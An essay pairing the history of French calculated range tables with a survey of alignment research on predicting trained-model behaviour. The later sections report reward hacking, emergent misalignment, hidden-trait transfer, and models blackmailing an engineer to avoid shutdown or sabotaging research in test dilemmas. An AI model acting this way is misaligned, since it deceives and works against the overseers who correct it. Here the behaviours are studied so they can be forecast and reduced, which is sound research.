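
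## Why calculated range tables were adopted, and how they failed in 1914–15

A range table lists the elevation a gunner needs for each distance. The French navy could make one by firing the gun at many elevations, or by calculating the shell's path from a drag law and firing only a few shots as a check. Its officers disagreed for half a century about which method to trust.

### Hélie's case against calculation

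Hélie opened his 1865 treatise by stating that mechanics alone cannot answer the questions of gunnery, because only observation reveals the forces on a shell. He used formulas to summarise trials and expected each formula to last only a short time, since the navy usually ordered trials to meet immediate needs, and a law based on them held only over a narrow range of conditions. He also used theory when it suited him. Aubin points out that Piton-Bressant had derived his formula from the equations of motion, and that Hélie adopted the formula but carefully removed the derivation.

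Didion had taken the opposite view in 1848. He accepted that a gunner firing at a visible target could find the right elevation from a few trial shots. But those shots would not give the shell's speed on arrival, its time of flight or its angle of fall, which Didion thought gunners often needed. A time fuse has to burn for as long as the shell is in the air. A shell that falls steeply can land behind a wall that would stop one on a flatter path, and a shell's speed on arrival determines how much armour it can pierce. Measuring all of these at every distance would take far more work than noting where shells land.

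Hélie probably had the stronger case at first. Didion's drag law was for round shot, and rifled guns soon made it obsolete. Without a reliable law for pointed shells, calculated flight times looked exact but could be badly wrong. Admiral Jurien de la Gravière presented Hélie's work to the Academy of Sciences in 1885 and defended it as "scientifically-led empiricism". But in 1906 Charbonnier accused Hélie of having "the superstition of experiments". By then the Commission had the measured drag law that Hélie had lacked for most of his career.

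Hélie's method became harder to defend as guns changed faster. Every new gun, shell or powder fell outside the limits of the officers' old formulas, and the trials needed to replace those formulas became more expensive as the price of a cannon shot rose.

### Following a shell in short arcs

The alternative was Euler's method of 1753, which the French called calculation by successive arcs. The second edition of Hélie's treatise, published in 1884 and mostly written by Hugoniot, showed that the method could be as accurate as anyone wanted if the arcs were short enough.

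The calculation uses the equation of motion from the first section. If R is the rate at which the air slows the shell, and the shell's path turns downwards by a small angle Δτ (in radians), its horizontal speed falls by:

$$\Delta v_x = \frac{vR}{g}\,\Delta\tau$$

Dividing the new horizontal speed by the cosine of the new angle gives the shell's speed at the end of the arc. If the angle falls from τ₁ to τ₂ and the average horizontal speed is v̄ₓ, the arc takes a time of:

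$$\Delta t = \frac{\bar v_x\,(\tan\tau_1 - \tan\tau_2)}{g}$$

Suppose a shell leaves the gun at 600 metres per second and an elevation of 10°, and that the air slows it by 18 metres per second every second at that speed. Its horizontal speed is 600 cos 10°, or 590.9 metres per second. Over an arc of 2°, or 0.0349 radians, its horizontal speed falls by 600 × 18/9.81 × 0.0349, or 38.4 metres per second, to 552.5. Dividing by cos 8° gives the shell's speed at the end of the arc, 557.9 metres per second. The calculator looks up the slowing at this new speed and starts the next arc. Here the slowing is proportional to the square of the speed, as it was for fast shells in the law that Gossot used.

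| Angle of the path | Speed at start (m/s) | Slowing (m/s²) | Loss of horizontal speed (m/s) | Speed at end (m/s) | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° to 8° | 600.0 | 18.0 | 38.4 | 557.9 | 2.09 | 1,192 |
| 8° to 6° | 557.9 | 15.6 | 30.9 | 524.4 | 1.94 | 1,042 |
| 6° to 4° | 524.4 | 13.8 | 25.7 | 497.1 | 1.82 | 928 |

After three arcs the shell has flown for 5.8 seconds, covered about 3,160 metres and climbed nearly 400. The calculator continues through 0°, where the shell stops climbing, and on to negative angles until the shell returns to ground level. The last arc gives the range, time of flight, angle of fall and speed on arrival, which are the figures Didion wanted.

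These arcs give a rather crude result, because the calculation applies the resistance at the start of each arc to the whole arc. The shell meets less resistance as it slows, so the calculated speed is too low. This drag law is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact speed at 4° is 503.9 metres per second, so the table's figure is 1.3% too low. Arcs of 1° give 500.7, which roughly halves the error. Didion instead improved accuracy by using the average resistance over each arc.

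A calculator can estimate the error without knowing the exact answer. The results for 2° and 1° arcs differ by 3.6 metres per second. If halving the arcs halves the error, the 1° result should still be about 3.6 too low, and it is actually 3.2 too low. *The need for accuracy and smoothness in numerical simulations* (2024) applies the same idea to six types of howitzer shell, using Euler's method with drag tables and time steps from four seconds down to about two thousandths of a second.

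But this check covers only errors in the calculation. If the values in the drag table are 10% too high, using shorter arcs will bring the result closer to the wrong path. Hugoniot's assurance about accuracy was therefore of limited use to gunners until they had good measurements of drag.

### What Gossot gained

Gossot used the method in 1887–88 for two new guns, a 34-centimetre and a 90-millimetre. One or two shots can be enough to find the ballistic coefficient that makes the calculated range match the measured one. The same coefficient is then used for other elevations, and a few more shots test the result. Hélie's coefficient, by contrast, changed with range.

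Charbonnier later listed the benefits of calculation. The Commission needed very few shots for each table and could in effect multiply them by calculation. It could obtain accurate values for parts of the flight that nobody had observed. It could also calculate any path for any gun in advance, provided it had good estimates of the gun's muzzle velocity and the shell's ballistic coefficient.

Hélie's opponents had won the argument about calculation, but their method was semi-empirical and still relied on experiments like his for the drag table and the ballistic coefficient. Even Charbonnier, who welcomed the "brisky wind of theory" at Gâvre, wrote that theory was not meant to replace experiment.

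The method's main drawback was that it was tedious. Gossot thought no simpler solution was possible, but Charbonnier found the calculations long and inelegant. He said the method was only a computing procedure and hoped for a proper theory.

### Rules for trials and for theories

Charbonnier told the Commission to calculate every result before firing, to test in the harshest conditions, and never to fire a useless shot. He traced these rules to Francis Bacon.

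Calculating the range before firing makes it harder to explain away a bad result, as Robins did by blaming damp and wind. If an officer has written down 5,000 metres and the shell falls at 4,700, he can still blame the wind, but everyone can see that the prediction failed. Testing under harsh conditions prevents a theory from gaining a good record through easy tests. Maxime Crémieux, a later president of the Commission, added that its reports clearly recorded disagreements between theory and experiment, so later officers could see where the methods needed work.

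Charbonnier also advised anyone who wanted gunners to use a theory to calculate all the necessary tables in full, give detailed numerical examples, and prepare printed sheets with columns ready for the numbers. An assistant with a sheet like the table above could calculate a trajectory without understanding the equation behind it. He warned that a theorist who skipped this work would probably win some admiration but never see the theory in use.

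Once the Commission had tested a method, the navy formally adopted it. Aubin writes that using any other method after that amounted to disobeying an order. This must have helped keep the tables consistent, but it also made the methods slow to change.

### A short cut for flat trajectories

When Charbonnier became president in 1906, he chose a faster method that Siacci had published in 1880. Siacci replaced the shell's speed v with a "pseudo-velocity" u:

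$$u = \frac{v\cos\tau}{\cos\alpha}$$

Here α is the gun's elevation and τ is the angle of the path at each moment. After this change, ballisticians could solve the equation using four functions of u, which they had to tabulate only once. A person could then calculate most features of a trajectory in fewer than thirty simple operations, without working through the path arc by arc.

The method works well when u stays close to v, as it does in a fairly flat trajectory. At the top of the path τ is zero, so u is v divided by cos α. This makes u 3.5% greater than v for an elevation of 15° and 41% greater for 45°. Siacci also set a correction factor to 1, which was reasonable only for flat fire. Aubin puts the method's limit at 15° in one history and 20° in another.

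This hardly mattered to a navy that expected to fire directly at ships it could see. The Commission extended the method with tables for wind and the spin of the shell, and Anne, one of its engineers, reported this work in 1912 and 1913. The Commission printed the complete set of tables in January 1916, but the war had already made them obsolete.

### August 1914

Before the war, French artillery writers were confident that ballistics had met every practical need. When fighting began, most of the staff at Gâvre volunteered for active service, and most technical work stopped. The five officers who remained asked repeatedly to go to the front, and their superiors refused each time.

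The army was even less prepared. Its artillery school at Fontainebleau gave barely four lessons on ballistics and firing tables. Henri Batailler, who had taught the course there, died in the fighting on 9 June 1915.

The war soon required calculations that the navy had not planned for. Armies hid their guns behind hills and fired over them, often at high elevations, at targets the gunners could not see. The French also moved naval and siege guns to the front, where crews used them in ways their designers had not intended. By Galileo's formula, a gun at 15° reaches only half its greatest range, so crews had to raise their guns above Siacci's limit to reach farther.

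Aircraft were an even harder problem, because a range table gives only the place where a shell comes down. An anti-aircraft gunner needs the shell's height and distance throughout its flight, so that the fuse will set it off near the target. Shells fired high also pass through thinner air, but the Commission's main equation usually treated the air as equally dense at every height. Air at 5,000 metres is only about 60% as dense as at sea level.

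### Complaints from the front

Aubin collects many complaints from officers about the tables. In May 1915 General de Castelnau's headquarters reported that the official tables for the army's standard 75-millimetre gun did not match the charts issued to its motorised batteries, even for trajectories that gunners used regularly. Hippolyte Parodi, an electrical engineer who later ran the army's table-making service, said that nearly all the tables in use were "clearly false". Some gave a longer range for a shell that left the gun more slowly at the same elevation. This is impossible if everything else is the same, and anyone who had compared the tables should have noticed it without test firing.

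Jules-Émile Henches, an anti-aircraft officer, complained that mathematicians had used complicated methods to get results slightly worse than the ones he had been using for six months. Some units corrected their tables by firing and used their own versions. The mathematician Henri Lebesgue later pointed out that this left the army with several tables made from many shots in poor experimental conditions, instead of one made carefully behind the lines.

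The elevation limit explains only part of this. Everyone at Gâvre knew that the short cut worked only for flat fire, so its failure at high elevations confirmed the stated limit. The Commission had no ready replacement for higher elevations. The disagreements over ordinary trajectories and the impossible ranges must have had other causes, such as poor calculation or checking. Parodi blamed archaic and simplified methods. These problems were mostly in the army's tables, so they are weaker evidence against the naval Commission's methods. However, gunners did find faults in the Gâvre function itself once they had better weather measurements. Its errors had previously been too small to notice among the other causes of a miss.

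Maurice Garnier, a naval engineer on the Commission, replied that ballistics before the war had been good enough for "all practical requirements". Aubin takes this to mean muzzle velocities up to 850 metres per second and elevations up to 20°. Garnier may have been largely right within those limits, but gunners now had to fire beyond them.

### "Just a mathematician"

On 12 October 1915 Charbonnier told his superiors that his staff could not keep up, and asked for university professors. He suggested Jules Haag, a young professor of mechanics who was supervising ammunition production at a Michelin factory. Haag had been asked to calculate the paths of bombs dropped from aircraft, and had just published an improvement to the usual methods. He had complained to his old teacher that his superiors saw him as "just a mathematician", useful only as a calculating machine. Haag left for Gâvre before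 the end of the month. About a dozen mathematicians, physicists and astronomers eventually worked there.

The Commission went back to Euler's method of arcs, which works at any elevation. Haag studied the method's errors, which came partly from assuming that resistance followed a square law within each arc and partly from approximations in the calculation. The existing rule was to end an arc before the path had turned by 5° or the shell had lost 50 metres per second. All three arcs in the table above satisfy this rule. Haag showed that it made the calculation much more precise than necessary in some parts of a trajectory and not precise enough in others. He replaced it with a rule that kept the relative error in each arc below 1 in 500.

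Haag also found a way to calculate the effect of small changes in muzzle velocity, elevation or ballistic coefficient without working out the whole path again. Gunners needed these corrections because worn barrels, cold powder and changes in the weather all affected their shots. In Galileo's formula, which ignores air resistance, range grows with the square of the speed, so a muzzle velocity 1% too low shortens the range by about 2%. There is no such simple rule when air resistance is included.

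Haag and Garnier presented their method in January 1917. Later that year Osée Marcus, a mathematics teacher working as a calculator, pointed out that simpler approximations would be faster. Garnier agreed that mathematically elegant formulas could be more trouble than they were worth. The Commission adopted the revised version in September, and the French used it until after the Second World War.

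The remedy combined better calculation with many more measurements by the Commission. Its anti-aircraft section found a shell's ballistic coefficient from one or two shots, then calculated 19 trajectories, each twice to catch mistakes. It then fired 60 to 80 shots, made 1,000 to 1,200 observations with cameras and surveying instruments, and used weather balloons to measure the air. The calculators used these results to correct the tables, then drew charts of the trajectories, with lines joining the points that shells reached after the same time of flight. Each type of shell for the 75-millimetre gun needed more than 40 sheets. *The “Étude F2a n. 105” of J. Kampé de Fériet* (2022) examines a report of about 330 pages that two of the scientists wrote on this photographic work in 1918–19.

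### Firing without a trial shot

Correcting the aim from where the first shells landed was slow, used up ammunition and warned the enemy. By late 1917, according to General Herr, French artillery could open fire almost at once on any point it could locate on a map, even at night or in fog. The army used such surprise bombardments in its 1918 offensives.

This is a much harder test than matching the results of trials on a beach, because the gunners had to set their aim before seeing where any shell landed. But Herr and the ballisticians had reason to praise their own work, and their accounts give no figures for how close the first shells fell. Accurate maps, weather reports and locating enemy guns by sound also helped, so we cannot tell from the victories of 1918 how much of the improvement came from the tables.

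Lebesgue had helped to direct a team in Paris that calculated more than a thousand trajectories, each done independently by two people. In 1919 he wrote that the work had been useful because the proving grounds were too busy to fire enough trials, but that the laws of air resistance and air density were still too uncertain for any calculation to compete with pure experiment. He was right that better arithmetic could not correct bad measurements. But the tables from Gâvre combined calculation with a great many new measurements, which was largely what he wanted.

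Britain and the United States brought in scientists too. The physiologist Archibald Hill led a British team that included the mathematicians John Littlewood, Edward Milne and Ralph Fowler. In the United States, the astronomer Forest Ray Moulton became the first head of the army's ballistics branch, and the mathematicians Oswald Veblen, Gilbert Bliss and Thomas Gronwall worked on firing tables. British and American calculators divided a shell's flight into short intervals of time, while the French divided it by changes of angle.

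Histories of the British and American work often present it as scientists solving a problem that soldiers could not. Aubin thinks this fits France poorly, because most French ballisticians had studied advanced mathematics at the École polytechnique and already had a workable method. The scientists who joined them spent much of their time on routine calculation, and some had to learn Morse code to communicate between observation posts. The new kinds of fire affected every army, and Britain and America also needed outside help, which suggests that French military habits were not the only cause of the trouble in 1914.

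### Had earlier theory helped gunners?

Historians disagree about how useful ballistic theory was before calculated range tables were adopted. In *Ballistics in the Seventeenth Century* (1952), A. Rupert Hall argued that 17th-century mathematicians did little for working gunners, whose guns and powder were too irregular for a better theory to help. The Museum of the History of Science in Oxford gives this view some support, noting that the mathematics of air resistance soon became too difficult for ordinary gunners and that gunnery manuals kept to Tartaglia's ideas long after better ones were available.

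Steele argues that Robins and Euler revolutionized ballistics in the eighteenth century, and that Robins showed his theory was useful for muskets. One objection is that armies kept using smoothbore muskets for another hundred years, although Robins had shown how erratically their bullets flew. Steele answers that armies knew about the problem but could not manufacture suitable rifles and were slow to change.

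Napoleon's notes from artillery school in 1788–89 slightly support Steele's case. They connect Robins's experiments to practical advice on powder charge, barrel length and the value of rifling. Theory could therefore inform the choice of a gun and its charge even when it didn't help with aiming. But the notes show only what a student learned, and his teachers may have had reasons other than practical use for teaching it. According to Baudin's *Review of “Engineering the Revolution” by Ken Alder*, the French artillery schools selected students for mathematical ability far beyond what they would need in the field. In his 1997 book, Alder accepts that Robins and Euler put ballistics on a new basis but thinks Steele overrates Robins's scientific contribution.

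Hall and Steele can both be largely right, because they are writing about different centuries. Before Robins, nobody could measure muzzle velocity, so gunners had little data to put into a better theory. By the nineteenth century, some gunners were using calculated tables. A Prussian captain named Otto improved Euler's method and calculated tables that remained in use until late in the century, according to Tournès (2015) in *Euler-Otto's ballistic tables*. Tournès had earlier dated the tables to 1834 rather than 1842 and extended their use into the twentieth century, but either way they lasted for decades. He still judges the whole effort a "relative failure", because it produced neither a good law of air resistance nor a simple solution to the equation. The long use of Otto's tables does not show how accurate they were, because gunners who could see their shells land could correct for a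 table's mistakes.

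## Predictions of how trained models will behave

Charbonnier told the officers at Gâvre to calculate every result before they fired. Alignment researchers usually train a model first, observe what it does, and then look for an explanation. But some have fitted a rule to one set of cases and tested it on another, and a few committed to the rule before collecting the test data.

### Forecasting rare failures

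Running 3,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below about one in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each trial by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. They call the chance that a prompt causes a failure its elicitation probability. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. They could often calculate this probability without waiting for a failure, because a language model's token probabilities give the probability of any particular answer.

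A service that handles more prompts will receive more unusually effective ones, so the forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Extreme-value theory deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of only three shapes. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumed that the scores had a Gumbel tail, one of the three. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, a Gumbel tail implies that:

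$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They fitted C and k to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended the curve to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could expect failures in a large release even though the small test had produced none.

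To test the method, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

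The team then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different sets of developer instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

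This is an empirical law with some mathematical basis for its form. Its domain of validity is narrow, because the team tested it only on the same model, with prompts from the same source, and on samples up to about 1,000 times as large. It would not cover attackers who change their prompts in response to refusals.

### Laws for over-optimising a reward model

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, so too much optimisation produces answers that score well but are worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. They optimised answers against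 a small reward model and recorded the large one's score as the true score.

In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The further this selection moves the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write, the greater the optimisation. The team measured this distance as d, where:

$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The true score R followed:

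$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, R peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers R to about 1.16.

Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. They called this a "true advance prediction" and found that the formula predicted the results accurately. Choosing from 60 times as many answers raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test extrapolated less far than the number of answers suggests. They found no satisfactory formula for the small reward model's own score.

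Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to earn more reward, needed a different formula:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so the distance d can't be used to compare the two methods. But within reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so α was a good candidate for a stable variable.

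A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), applied the second formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, the same problem the nineteenth-century drag laws had. The general pattern of improvement followed by decline is better established. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

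Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, started from theory instead. They treated the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with spread σ. The best of N such draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A data set of M comparisons between two answers covers at most 2M answers, so the developer can't learn enough from it to do better than picking the best of those. With K as the limit on d², the greatest possible gain is:

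$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that extra data soon brings little benefit. Raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 11%.

They tested the predicted dependence on data by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on the choices of a 70-billion-weight reward model. A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the best true score. But they fitted a and b to the same results, so the formula is semi-empirical. The square root fitted better than plain ln M for the larger reward models, but the two did about equally well for the smallest. The formula still needs to be tested on people's preferences, because a reward model again stood in for people.

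### Predicting when a model will start to cheat

Optimisation can also teach a model to exploit a flaw in its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. A model learning to program might, for example, write its own test that passes any program. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts would be hacks. A model's hacking rate before training predicted this step poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

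For each programming problem, their simulator stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It does not represent the model's weights. At each step it draws some attempts at random and adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards those attempts would earn. A rewarded hack on one problem can also make hacking more likely on others. The team estimated the strength of these effects from ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. They then simulated eight new training recipes for a model with 4 billion weights, starting from that model's behaviour before training.

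The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Using five real runs to predict five others of the same recipe gave a larger error, 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. The team also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the training problems and trained real models on them. Hacking took over later than with four standard orderings, by 96.6% on average.

Deng and colleagues measured a few cases and then calculated new ones, as Gossot did at Gâvre. Their method, like his, has a narrow domain. The simulator covers one pool of problems, one family of models and two known loopholes, and it needs a program that can recognise each hack. If a larger model found a loophole that the small one never tried, the reference runs would contain no data for predicting it.

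### A theorem about hidden traits

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

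They also proved a theorem about when this should happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. If the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on the outputs, the teacher's outputs have changed by JΔ. For a student that learns to copy them under a squared-error loss, the first step of gradient descent is:

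$$s = \eta J^{T}J\Delta, \quad\text{so}\quad s\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the data are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point, so later steps may go in a different direction.

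*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simple experiment close to the theorem's conditions. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has spare outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to copy those spare outputs on random noise, yet it picks up some of the teacher's skill with digits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that in language models, too, the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, so the theorem's condition of a shared starting point is important.

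It has been much less useful for predicting whether a particular language model will pick up a trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was weak when this addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on the standard instructions placed before each conversation. One model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training with the standard instructions, it named them 50.4% of the time with those instructions present and 12.9% of the time without them.

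*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no effect in three models after training all their weights. The effect also did not appear with plain gradient descent, though it did with methods such as Adam. These results don't contradict the theorem, even though it describes a plain gradient step on all the weights, because it doesn't specify how far the student will move, and the language models were trained on only sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs. Like Galileo's parabola, the theorem is correct under its own assumptions. But a developer who wants to know whether a data set will pass on a trait still has to train a model on it, especially since Cloud's most reliable results came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure is not public.

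### Emergent misalignment

A developer who trains a model on code with hidden security flaws would expect it to write more bad code. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that such training could also make a model give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. Other teams have since produced it by training models on bad advice or even harmless data, and through reinforcement learning, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes.

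The size of the effect varies widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 prompts from outside those subjects. *Position*, which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, used eight of Betley's questions. After training on harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of coherent responses were misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 4.52% were. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. If these figures are comparable, malicious data can't fully explain the effect.

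Researchers also can't yet say which models are vulnerable to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four of its models after fine-tuning on each of three data sets, even though some had behaved much better than the others beforehand.

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow training strengthens a general bad character that the model already learned from its pretraining text, which fits the work on persona vectors. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support, finding that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This makes the effect less mysterious, but the explanation came after the effect was discovered.

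*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) comes closer to a law. It compares the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject with the rate on another subject. After a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, the results for different models fell close to one straight line, with an R² of 0.97. The slope was 0.63 when training could change only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when it could change only the top three. If training raised the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%, and the rate for home repairs started at 10%, the home repair rate would rise to about 26% with the first slope and 18% with the second. A developer could use such a line to estimate how far unsafe behavior will spread, if the line also holds for new models.

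Researchers also disagree about whether developers can prevent the spread by adjusting the training. The straight line implies that changing hyperparameters generally can't stop it without also weakening what the model was meant to learn. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found no strong way around this. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping training early usually avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. The results may differ because the studies define learning differently. A model can master a task such as writing code before its behaviour changes elsewhere, but when it is trained to give unsafe answers, learning the task is harder to separate from misbehaving.

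### Forecasting misalignment from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) poses over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain data set would significantly increase a failure such as deception or flattery. Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly. On a balanced set where guessing would get 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%. This suggests that emergent misalignment is not obvious from the data.

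The team then split the task between an AI model and a simple statistical formula. The AI model read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly they encouraged bad behaviour. The formula combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model being trained was to it beforehand. The team fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using data sets not used in the fitting.

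This method got 69.7% right on the balanced set. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best model asked directly. About 22% of the cases were failures, so a forecaster who always answered 22% would have had an average squared error of 0.172. The method's error was 0.134, a modest improvement.

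The team also measured misalignment narrowly, with multiple-choice questions. When they removed suspicious examples from a real training set, models trained on the rest did better on these questions but showed little advantage in a broader audit of their conversations.

Forecasts of the size of a change can be much less accurate. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted, before fine-tuning, that a model would show a hidden preference for pandas 23.2% of the time, but the actual rate was 63.4%. The forecast was still a useful warning, because searches for suspicious words or meanings in the data had predicted zero.

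### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of how a developer corrected an alignment failure. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement of the later results, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

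Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Their main test averaged the results of three dilemmas, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with extra instructions to consider ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers, which explained why the harmful choice was wrong, worked much better.

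The best data set was quite different. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
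| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The last two rows look equally good, but the two models differed in a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate rose to 19%.

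Training on other kinds of data also generalized. The team trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of which targeted the dilemmas. With a large, well-made set, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, training on constitution documents also improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. This was a weak test of whether they would last, because the reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless. *Alignment Pretraining* used a harsher test, and its better-behaved models still became misaligned after training on bad data.

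Finally, the team added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, although the model never needed the tools. Scores on the dilemmas then improved slightly faster during training. The audit results for this change are less clear than those for the advice and the documents.

Anthropic's released models show the same difference between a test score and wider behaviour. The company reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A perfect score was therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the test for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for models without that training.

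This is skilled craft, better controlled than most. The team removed one ingredient at a time and checked the results on situations it had not trained for. It had reasons to expect that the constitution documents would help, but it did not predict by how much. It found several results surprising and says it doesn't fully understand why some of the methods work. "Explain the reasons as well as showing the behaviour" is a good rule of thumb for the next training run. To become an empirical law, it would need a measure of how well data explain reasons and a curve relating that measure to behaviour outside the test.

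### Will the results hold for the next model?

*Alignment Forecasting* offers the most direct evidence that a prediction can carry over to more capable models, because its formula came from weaker models and still worked on stronger ones. However, it used GPT-5 to read the training data, and at least one of the models it made forecasts about, GPT-4.1, was older than GPT-5. A developer about to train its most capable model yet would have to use a weaker one to read the data. In *SimHack*, a prediction also carried over to a model nearly seven times as large, but both models were small and from the same family.

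Other results change with size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of emergent misalignment, so a developer who tested only small models could have concluded that the problem hardly existed. More encouragingly, when Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion weights against the same reward model, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both. But they compared only two sizes, and they warned that their laws might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

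Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods change with scale. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it changed other parts of training at the same time. A more capable model may also recognise the fictional dilemmas as tests, which would weaken the link between its score and its behaviour elsewhere.

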